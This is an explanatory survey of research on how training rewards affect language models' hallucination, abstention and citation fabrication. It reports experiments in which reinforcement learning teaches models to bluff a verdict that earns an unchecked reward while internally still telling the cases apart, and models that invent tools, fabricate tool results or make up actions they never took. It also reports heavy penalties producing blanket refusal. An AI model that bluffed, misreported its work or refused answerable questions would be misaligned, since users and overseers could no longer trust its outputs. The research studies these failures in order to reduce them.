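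A more serious problem is that penalizing mistakes helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. If it can't, its best policy is to answer everything or nothing, depending on its overall accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy suggests that models sometimes can't tell. Changing the scoring would not make a model withhold an answer it is confident in, unless training also made it better at detecting what it doesn't know.

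The SimpleQA figures suggest that current models have at least some of this ability. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, and 46% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 24% for o4-mini. If it knew about as much as o4-mini and had abstained at random, only about 24% of its answers would have been right. The models may differ in what they know, but the difference would have to be large to explain this gap if the abstentions were random. Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model needs less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to work out how confident to be.

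### What the account predicts

Unlike a pure capability account, the incentive account predicts that two copies of a model with the same knowledge will fabricate at different rates if only one was trained with a penalty for mistakes. A model trained with stated confidence targets should also abstain more on the same question when the instructions announce a higher penalty. Such a change would not show whether the model had been guessing out of habit or knowingly, since rewards could change either kind of guessing.

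The two accounts also differ on what happens as models learn more. A model that knows more has to guess on fewer questions. But if training never made abstaining worthwhile, the model should still answer nearly all the questions it has to guess on, as o4-mini did on SimpleQA.

If graders judge reference lists by appearance, training should lead the model to produce lists of the requested length even when it can't recall enough papers, because a short list looks incomplete. GPT-4o's psychiatric reviews fit this prediction, although the request for at least 20 references could have had the same effect without such training. Fabrication should also be more common in details that raters seldom check than in equally difficult details that they do check. Heavier penalties for mistakes would not help if nobody discovered the mistakes, but having raters open the sources should reduce fabrication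 even if the model learned no new papers. Naboulsi tested the role of appearance more directly, using a preference model trained on features of citations.

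## Experiments that change the reward

Researchers can test the incentive account directly by training copies of one model with different rewards. The copies start with the same knowledge, so any difference after training comes from the reward or from something they learned because of it.

### Paying for a claim without checking it

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models on tasks where a bluff always earns a reward and an honest answer earns one only if it passes a check. In one task, the model reads a Python function and decides whether it is correct. One function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression but multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. It returns 7 instead of 9 for the fifth term of 1, 3, 5, …

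If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails. A program checks that input, and the model earns r points if the function does fail on it and nothing if it doesn't. Tests can't show that a function is right for every input, so the answer "correct" earns b points without any check, even when it is a bluff about a buggy function.

Let p be the share of the model's failing inputs that pass the check. An honest attempt earns pr points on average and a bluff earns b, so reinforcement learning should favour honesty when

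pr/b > 1

Most of the experiments use a logic puzzle with the same structure. The model reads some facts, some rules and a goal, and decides whether the goal follows. If it answers that the goal doesn't follow, it must list everything that does, and a program checks the list. If it answers that the goal follows, it gets 0.6 points even when its proof is invalid. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately left this loophole to imitate the code task, although they could have given invalid proofs no points.

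In one set of runs, 77% of the lists from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters passed the check at the start, and a valid list earned 0.737 points. An honest attempt therefore earned about 0.57 points on average, slightly less than a bluff (pr/b = 0.95). Suppose the model answers one puzzle eight times, with two bluffs and six honest attempts. The average reward is about 0.577, so each bluff has an advantage of +0.023 and each honest attempt an average advantage of −0.008. The update moves the model slightly towards bluffing. If 87% of its lists passed, the advantages would be −0.031 for a bluff and +0.010 for an honest attempt, and the same reward would favour honesty. Bluffs and honest attempts earn the same average reward at a pass rate of about 81%.

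Bottman and Oblomkov tested the condition in four versions of the puzzle, with two code models, and on school arithmetic. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the test items where a bluff was possible. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. Most runs with pr/b below 1 collapsed, but some recovered.

### The checker and the lottery

The recoveries happened because the models got better at the task. To show this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewards lists at random, valid or not, as often as the starting model's lists would have passed the checker. Both give the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's rises as the model improves.

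With pr/b at 0.95, they trained four copies with each reward. Under the checker, honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 training steps. In all four lottery runs, honest verdicts ended at 1% or less. The pass rate in the checked runs had risen to 86 or 87%, above the 81% at which honesty begins to earn more reward. Almost all of that rise was real improvement rather than the result of models skipping the harder puzzles.

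The title calls this a race because the attempts have to improve before bluffs replace them. When pr/b was 0.80, bluffs replaced the attempts first in the checked runs too.

This result makes it hard to separate the effects of ability and incentives, because the condition multiplies p, which measures ability, by r/b, which measures the incentive. The effect of each therefore depends on the other. For example, a more skilful model can stay honest under a reward that makes a weaker one bluff.

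Whether a model bluffs also depends on the rewards it was trained with before the final one. On harder puzzles, the researchers first trained a model with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists, then switched to a reward under which the untrained model had a ratio of 0.92. The model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When they used this less favourable reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, then rose to between 20% and 47% by the end.

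### The early dip and the ceiling

The simple condition considers only buggy functions, but training also includes correct ones, on which "correct" is the right answer. Learning to say "correct" there can make the model say it about buggy functions too. The fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o · c)/(W_t · b)

Each function has a weight h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model calls it buggy. The weight is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same verdict. W_t is the total weight of the buggy functions, and W_o is the total weight of the correct ones. The pass rate p̃ is like p, but functions with more weight count for more. The term c is how much more reward the right verdict earns than the wrong one on a correct function. The term s measures how strongly an update on a correct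 function shifts the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy function. If s is close to 1, training is in effect adjusting a single tendency to call every function "correct" or "buggy".

For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen code model, Bottman and Oblomkov measured p̃ at 0.67, W_o/W_t at 1.04 and s at 0.89. In the code task c equals b, so κ is about 0.92. In one run b was 0.3 and r was 0.51. This made pr/b 1.25, so by the simple condition honesty should rise. But p̃r/b was 1.14, well below the required 1.92. Before training, the model called 66% of buggy functions buggy. This fell to 26% after ten steps and to zero after 30. By then the model had almost stopped calling correct functions buggy, so W_o and κ had shrunk. Honesty recovered to 39% by step 100, when the run ended.

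Training the same model only on buggy functions, which sets κ to zero, removed the dip. After 10 steps the model called 92% of buggy functions buggy, but after 30 steps it also called every correct function buggy.

Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily has a similar effect. The researchers predicted from their measurements that models would start to recognise fewer correct functions once pr/b passed about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, two code models still recognised 79% and 78% of correct functions, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the prediction fits both models. Too large a reward for flagging doubtful references might likewise teach a model to flag real ones.

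### What the collapsed models still represent

A model that bluffs may have lost the ability to tell the two types of puzzle apart, or it may have kept the ability and stopped reporting the result. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe that distinguished the two types with 99% accuracy. When they applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models, it still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores had shifted, so at its original cut-off the probe misclassified 55 to 98% of the puzzles whose goal did not follow.

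The researchers conclude that the models were bluffing. The ranking shows that the distinction was still present in the activations, so the collapse was not simply a loss of skill. It doesn't show that the rest of the model could use the distinction, and the shift in scores leaves that uncertain. In one run, honest verdicts fell to 6% at step 80 and were back at 81% by step 120. That seems too fast for the model to have relearned the task, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

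### From puzzles to citations

These experiments show that a reward can make a model bluff even when it has what it needs to answer honestly. They are much weaker evidence about why commercial models invent sources. The experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov say the threshold has not been tested in larger models or on open-ended tasks.

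The puzzles and functions also contain everything the model needs, whereas a model citing from memory may have no suitable paper to recall. To bluff in these tasks, a model only has to give one of two fixed verdicts, but to fabricate a reference it has to invent a title, authors and venue. The researchers created the loophole intentionally. When they rewarded only valid proofs and lists, the models stayed at least 90% honest. No experiment on small models can show whether companies leave a similar loophole in their training.

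The simple comparison of rewards probably applies most widely. A reference that no grader opens is certain to receive credit, just as the unchecked "correct" is. The measured values of κ and the ceiling depend on the task and the model, so there is little reason to expect the same values for citations.

### Paying for "I don't know"

The arithmetic experiment is closer to citing from memory, because the model can abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a small Qwen model one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model initially got 70% of its answers right, so by the same break-even rule as for confidence targets, abstaining should start to score higher than answering at a penalty of 2.34 points.

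With a penalty of about 0.6, the model abstained on 1 to 3% of test problems. With a penalty of 2.9, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy had improved enough to make answering worthwhile. With a penalty of 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The penalty strongly affected how often the model answered, but the model did not learn to judge each problem separately. A developer who penalised fabricated references this heavily might get a model that cites nothing.

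In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) got models to abstain more selectively. They trained models on factual questions with either a binary reward (+1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else) or a ternary one (+1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer). Their binary reward has the same effect as binary grading, because only the differences between scores matter. The table shows averages over four sets of questions for models without search results. The abstention rates are the shares left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

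| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ternary | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ternary | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention in both models. Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward reduced Llama's right answers by 5.7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 42.8 points. Llama tended to abstain on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly, so 60% of the answers it still gave were right, compared with 37% under the binary reward. On a set of hard questions that almost none of the models could answer, the model trained with the ternary reward (here with search results) abstained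 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the binary reward answered nearly all of them wrongly.

In another comparison, Wei and colleagues changed only the reward for abstaining. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5 increased Llama's abstentions from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7% and reduced its wrong answers from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. Its right answers also fell, from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. All three rates shifted further with each increase, which is good evidence that the reward caused the change.

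A binary reward can also reduce errors, though. When Llama had search results to read, binary training reduced its wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%, because the model learned to use the documents better. It also almost completely stopped abstaining, so it guessed whenever the documents didn't help.

### The hallucination tax

Training only on answerable problems can also make models refuse less often. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained models on about 40,000 such problems from mathematics competitions. They invited the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, but never rewarded that reply. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters refused to answer 30% of a separate set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards.

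In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the task is to find it from the average of those that remain. The original problem specifies that the list starts at 1, and the altered version leaves this out. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Another model, whose training had included unanswerable problems, pointed out that the question has no unique answer.

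Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusals only on those. The Qwen model then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy was the same as with ordinary training on one mathematics test (72%), but lower on a test of school problems (85% instead of 90%) and on a set of competition problems (50% instead of 57%). A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

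The Qwen model's refusal rate on factual questions that have no answer also rose, from 9% to 99%, even though the extra training problems were all mathematical. This looks encouraging for citations, but the study's answerable questions are all mathematical too, so the model may also have started refusing factual questions that it could answer.

Later methods, several of which Bottman and Oblomkov describe, try to prevent such over-refusal. Gao and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed ternary reward can cause early over-abstention to persist, so their method, KARL, lets the model explore before a separate stage calibrates when it abstains. Another 2026 method, AWA-RL, adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. Arora and colleagues (2026) tie the reward for a safe fallback answer to the model's current success rate. All of these methods account for changes in the model's ability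 during training, since a reward for abstaining that suits the starting model may not suit it later.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of making a model choose between answering and abstaining, developers can have it report how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

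R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 points on average if the model reports 0.7, but only 0.40 if it reports complete certainty. In general, a model that reports its true chance p earns p² on average, so it does best to give its likeliest answer and report its confidence accurately.

The form of the penalty matters because, with the logarithmic penalty statisticians often use, a model could score better by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. That would earn 0 points, whereas an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average.

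Damani and colleagues compared this reward with an ordinary correctness reward on questions that require combining several passages, some of which they had removed. Accuracy rose from 39.7% before training to 63.0% with the ordinary reward and 62.1% with the new one. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.53 to 0.37 with the ordinary reward and to 0.03 with the new one. The improvement carried over only in part to six other sets of questions, where the error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one.

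Instructing the model reduced the error much less than changing the reward did. When the researchers told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

The ordinarily trained model's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). The probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers were much better (AUC 0.72). So the model had some information about its likely errors that its stated confidence did not reflect, and ordinary training did not reward reporting it. The new reward raised the AUC of stated confidence to 0.69. These results don't measure abstention, because the model still answered every question. It could still include an invented paper in a bibliography,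 even with an accurate "20% sure" beside it.

### Checking claims inside the reasoning

All these rewards judge the final response, but models also invent things while reasoning. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied models that solve chemistry problems, such as drawing a molecule from a description. While reasoning, these models often claim that a molecule contains a particular functional group, a small arrangement of atoms that gives the molecule characteristic properties. Software can check these claims exactly. Li and colleagues counted a claim as fabricated if the group was absent from the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, if there was one.

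They followed one model, Chem-R, through its training. In the original general-purpose model, 34.7% of such claims were fabricated. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry reduced this to 22.1%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer left it at 22.6%. The researchers then continued training, rewarding accuracy only if the reasoning contained no fabricated claims. The rate fell to 4.3%, while performance did not drop and the reasoning stayed about as long.

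The answer-only reward probably had so little effect because fabrication was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right, so the reward's effects on it cancelled out. On one task, Chem-R's right and wrong answers had nearly the same average fabrication score (6.4 and 6.8 out of 100), and about 31% of its right answers came with at least one fabricated claim. Replacing a true claim in the reasoning with a false one made only 5.1% of right answers wrong, whereas making the same change in the question made 41.3% wrong.

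This supports the view that a correctness reward alone doesn't adequately explain why a model invents papers while reasoning, and it shows that checking intermediate claims can greatly reduce fabrication. The last stage also gave the model additional training, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the fall, because the previous round of reinforcement learning had not reduced fabrication at all. Chemistry is easier than citation in one respect, because the model can check its claims against a molecule in the question or in its own draft, but it has nothing to check a paper recalled from memory against.

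### Rewarding references that exist

A student project at Stanford has applied the idea directly to citations. Earlier work, including factuality-aware training by Li and Ng, rewarded true statements, and Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, believes this to be the first training run that rewards a reference for existing. Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 without giving it a search tool, while a program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases. The reward was

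R = (N_valid − 2N_invalid)/N − 0.1 · k/|S|

where N is the number of references, N_valid and N_invalid are the numbers that passed and failed the check, and k/|S| is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references scored −1.

On 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each, the share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% at the best point in training. The number of references per answer hardly changed (7.2 before and 7.7 after), but the total number that passed the check rose from 168 to 287. Results improved on 30 of the 40 questions. With further training, the share of fabricated references rose again to 79.7%.

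This improvement may be smaller than it looks. The program rejected a reference if its digital object identifier led to a different paper, even if the title was real. Such references are corrupted rather than fabricated. The share of references with an identifier fell from 54% to 14%, so the model may partly have learned to leave out wrong identifiers for papers it could already name. The project also ran the training only once and chose its best point using the same 40 questions.

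The model also learned to prefer famous papers, whether or not they were relevant. A program that checks only whether a paper exists cannot penalise this. Before training, for example, the model answered a question about cannabidiol's effect on liver enzymes with a reference on that subject. Afterwards, it cited better-known work on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

Missing knowledge may explain part of the remaining 76.7%. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters fabricated only 68.5% without this training, so a larger memory helped more than the new reward did. But missing knowledge cannot explain why the smaller model kept listing so many references. An answer with no references scored −1, which was better than the model's average of −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best. The model presumably almost never left the references out, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen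 behaviour that the model sometimes produces. A reward that scores abstention higher than fabrication may therefore fail to teach a model to abstain.

### From remedy to cause

The binary-reward runs are the most direct evidence that training can cause guessing. Wei and colleagues started with models that abstained on about 15% of questions, and training with the binary reward eliminated nearly all of those abstentions. Copies of the same models trained with the ternary reward abstained far more often, a difference that missing knowledge cannot explain. Developers who use similar rewards on questions a model can sometimes guess should expect a similar result.

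It is harder to infer the original cause of fabrication from what reduces it. The chemistry model fabricated 34.7% of its claims before any chemistry training, so the later answer-only reward can't have been the original cause. Checking the claims still reduced the rate to 4.3%. Likewise, Llama 3.1 8B answered more than half of the factual questions wrongly before Wei and colleagues trained it. Those errors could have come from pretraining, from example answers containing facts the model had not learned, or from earlier rewards. A penalty for wrong answers would reduce them in each case, because it discourages guessing.

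To find the original cause, a developer would have to repeat the training of a model that fabricates, leave out the suspected reward, and keep everything else the same.

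## Whether training for reasoning raises hallucination

Companies rarely publish controlled experiments on their training, so most evidence about large reasoning models comes from comparing one model with another. In 2025 those comparisons seemed to conflict. OpenAI reported that two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, its internal set of questions about people, but DeepSeek had reported that R1 improved on SimpleQA.

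### More right answers and more wrong ones

The system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's report on the models' abilities and risks, gives an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each test (OpenAI, 2025). The two figures never add up to more than 100%, so presumably both are shares of all questions and the remainder is the share the model did not attempt. The last two columns below follow from that assumption.

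| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, but also more right ones. It attempted an extra 29% of the questions, which added 12 percentage points of right answers and 17 points of wrong ones. If o3 did about as well as o1 on the questions that o1 attempted, it was right on roughly 41% of the extra ones, compared with 75% of the rest. This looks more like a greater tendency to answer than a loss of knowledge. OpenAI similarly observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, but said the cause needs more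 research.

If a right answer earns one point, o3 scores higher than o1 on PersonQA unless each wrong answer loses more than about 0.7 points. The smaller o4-mini, however, gave fewer right answers than o1 and more wrong ones, which OpenAI attributes to its knowing less about the world.

The older PersonQA results suggest that reasoning models aren't always worse. The news article *OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) gives OpenAI's hallucination rates as 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5, two models without a reasoning stage. The reasoning model o1 had a lower rate than both. Outsiders can't examine these results closely because OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) pointed out.

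DeepSeek's report is also compatible with OpenAI's. R1's accuracy had improved, and o3 was more accurate than o1 on both tests, but a more accurate model may also give more wrong answers.

### The same two models with opposite results

Yao and colleagues, whose results for distilled models appear above, also tested reasoning models trained in other ways. Four of these were trained with both fine-tuning on worked reasoning and reinforcement learning, and all four were more accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points on SimpleQA and by 2.2 to 4.0 points on TriviaQA, an easier set of questions. The largest gain on SimpleQA was R1's, which got 28.5% right, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

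Three other models had gone through reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage. All three lost accuracy on TriviaQA, by 5.6 to 29.9 points, and two also lost accuracy on SimpleQA. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence of training reduces hallucination, but either stage alone tends to increase it.

Yao and colleagues compared models that other groups had released, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The models differ in size, data and developer as well as in training stages. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off, which tests the effect of reasoning before an answer but not the effect of training.

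They also measured only accuracy, which can't be used to tell false answers from missing ones. One model, asked about a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, repeated the same invented quotation until it reached its length limit and never gave an answer. The researchers counted this as a hallucination. The largest drop in accuracy on TriviaQA, from 45.4% to 15.5%, may therefore be partly due to answers that the model never finished.

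In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, however, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models on three tests and found that the reasoning model hallucinated more in every pair. One pair was again V3 and R1. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers fell from 53.0% for V3 to 45.2% for R1. On HalluQA, a Chinese test, it fell from 59.1% to 51.1%. On HaluEval, where the model must pick the correct answer from two, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 51.8%.

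The two studies got opposite results from the same two models, so the difference must come from what the tests measure rather than from the training sequence. SimpleQA and TriviaQA mainly test whether a model can recall a fact, and R1 was slightly better at this. The other tests also measure whether a model accepts a plausible falsehood. TruthfulQA counts a refusal to answer as truthful, so a model that abstains less can score lower even if it recalls facts just as well. Abstaining less can't explain the HaluEval result, because the model had to choose an answer.

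Li and Ng attribute the increase to reinforcement learning, but four of their six reasoning models learned to reason by distillation and had no reinforcement learning themselves. Some of those models' HaluEval scores are also suspiciously low. A distilled Qwen model was right only 11.6% of the time, when guessing between the two answers would be right half the time, probably because it often failed to give a choice that the researchers could score. In the same study, OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, although Li and Ng did not include these two models in their six pairs.

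In their survey, Hu and colleagues treat the effect of the full training sequence as an open question. The two studies don't support a general rule that reasoning training raises or lowers hallucination.

### Three proposed causes

Li and Ng propose three ways in which a reward for right final answers could cause hallucination. The first concerns questions that the model rarely gets right. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, only successful attempts produce an update. If the chance of success is p, the typical random variation in the update, relative to its average, is

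√((1 − p)/p)

This is 1 when the model succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds once in 100 attempts. Training on hard questions is therefore erratic, because many attempts teach the model nothing and an occasional one changes it a lot.

Li and Ng also argue that a model has to keep varying its answers to find the rare right ones, which makes false statements more likely. Finally, they argue, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it can remain confidently wrong.

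These arguments explain why reinforcement learning may fail to correct errors on the questions used in training. They do less to explain why a model trained mostly on mathematics and code would become worse at other subjects. The argument about variety also fits poorly with several studies that Hu and colleagues describe, in which reinforcement learning made a model's answers less varied. In all three proofs, the model cannot abstain, although losing the habit of abstaining is the effect that other experiments have shown most clearly.

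Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, to see where R1's errors began. Most of the errors came from a false step in the reasoning. The sample excludes questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so it can't show how often reasoning corrected V3's mistakes.

Their proposed remedy is better evidence that the reward matters. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions with relevant Wikipedia passages. A checking model scored each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. The update made false sentences less likely even when the attempt succeeded, and true sentences more likely even when it failed.

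This training raised the base model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4% and its accuracy on school mathematics from 65.2% to 89.5%. Another copy, trained on the same questions but rewarded only for the final answer, did worse on both HaluEval and competition mathematics. As in the chemistry experiment, checking claims in the reasoning reduced hallucination without a loss of skill.

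### Tools that do not exist

A reasoning model that works as an agent can invent a tool instead of a paper. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with requests that each required one of 296 tools, none of which the model had. In one task the model had no tools, and in another it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to admit that it could not fulfill the request. The researchers counted it as a hallucination if the model invented the missing tool, often with a made-up result, or tried to use the irrelevant one.

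Researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5 7B on tool-use problems with the same data and reward. Only one copy had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool.

| Model | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool-use problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

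Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase has more to do with reasoning than with reinforcement learning itself. However, the copy that reasoned also learned the task much better. It may have become more likely to call tools because its tool calls earned a reward more often.

That objection doesn't apply to another of their experiments, which trained the same model only on school mathematics problems. Its hallucination rate rose on both tool tests as training progressed, although the training involved no tools. Every problem presumably had an answer, so the model may have learned to always give one, as in the experiments by Song and colleagues. Yin and colleagues found that the mathematics training had changed the model's activations far more on tool requests than on mathematics problems, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain the hallucination.

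Their comparisons of released models gave mixed results. When no tool was available, the distilled version of Qwen2.5 7B invented tools in 74.3% of responses, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 96.3% and 62.5%. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3 8B raised its rate only from 4.1% to 5.4%, about four more responses out of 296, but when the model was given an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. Reasoning before answering therefore seems to matter less than how the model learned to reason, at least when no tool is available.

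In the task without tools, users referred to the missing tool as if it existed, so some models may have played along. But a lack of knowledge can't explain why a model would report a result from a tool it didn't have. Researchers have found that o3 similarly made up actions it hadn't taken.

Explicitly telling the model not to use tools missing from the prompt reduced the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference training that favoured honest admissions reduced it to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool-use problems also fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

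### Questions that have no answer

A dog owner may ask a chatbot how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some lack a necessary detail, some rest on a false premise, and others have no known answer.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models were a distilled version of Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1, which is based on Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention on questions that called for it fell by an average of 24%. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. A small language model classified responses as abstentions or not and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between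 models are unreliable.

Both of these reasoning models learned from worked examples, so the 24% figure is not evidence about reinforcement learning. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of questions, but not on those that lacked a detail. The last stage, reinforcement learning with a correctness reward on mathematics and instruction-following, reduced abstention. Unlike Yao and colleagues' comparison, this one isolates a single stage of one model's training.

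When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention rate stayed about the same on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

The models sometimes expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought and then gave definitive final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't use it to abstain. In the AbstentionBench tests, a prompt describing when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often. Part of the problem is therefore that the models don't abstain by default even when they can.

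Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because some measure accuracy and others measure abstention. Training can make a model more accurate but less likely to abstain. One would expect this when only correct answers are rewarded, and o3's results on PersonQA follow the same pattern.

### Errors that begin in the chain of thought

Everything already in a model's chain of thought influences what it writes next, including early guesses. Unless the model has marked a guess as one, it looks like any other statement. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often supplied a missing condition in a mathematics problem and then solved the completed problem. In the same way, a model could mention a half-remembered paper while reasoning and later list it as a source.

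Errors also have more chances to occur in a long chain of reasoning. Suppose an answer requires 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the answer, the chance of a right answer is only about 67%. If the model corrects half of its errors, the chance rises to about 82%. Whether more reasoning helps therefore depends on how many errors the extra steps add and how many the model corrects.

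Yao and colleagues used another language model to check three reasoning models' wrong answers for two kinds of failure. In one, which they call flaw repetition, the model keeps rewording the same mistaken line of thought while seeming to make fresh attempts. This occurred in 17.8% of the wrong SimpleQA answers from a model trained only by reinforcement learning, 9.7% from a distilled model, and 5.6% from a model with both kinds of training.

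The other failure is an answer that does not match the reasoning. When asked who founded the jazz band Red Hot Peppers, one model hesitantly settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning but answered Fred Hager. (The study treats Keppard as correct, but Jelly Roll Morton led the band, so both names were wrong.) Such mismatches made up 4.6% of wrong SimpleQA answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning alone and 1.0% from each of the other two models. The two failures together account for less than a quarter of each model's wrong answers. The rest presumably came from missing knowledge or ordinary mistakes in the reasoning.

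Training also affected how well agreement among a model's repeated answers indicated its reliability. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and treated the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. The calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.12 in a model with both kinds of training, but rose by 0.042 in one trained by reinforcement learning alone and by 0.073 in one distilled model. They report that probes could extract less information about uncertainty after partial training, but nine of the ten probe scores are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, so those nine aren't independent evidence.

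Reasoning is most likely to reduce errors when the model has something to check its draft against. When summarising documents they could consult, o3-mini at high reasoning effort hallucinated in 0.8% of cases and GPT-4o in 1.5%, according to the 2025 news article on o3. Reasoning sometimes helps even without documents or a search tool, as it did with GPT-5.5's references. But Hu and colleagues cite research in which longer reasoning did not reliably improve factual accuracy.

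### Hallucination rates in 2026

Developers have reported large improvements since o3, but not every new model has improved. According to Aigazine, a technology news site, OpenAI found at least one major error in 7.3% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% from GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% from GPT-5.2 Thinking. The prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so these rates are not comparable with those on PersonQA, whose questions are harder. The error rate per claim was lower, between 0.8% and 1.5%, because a response contains many claims.

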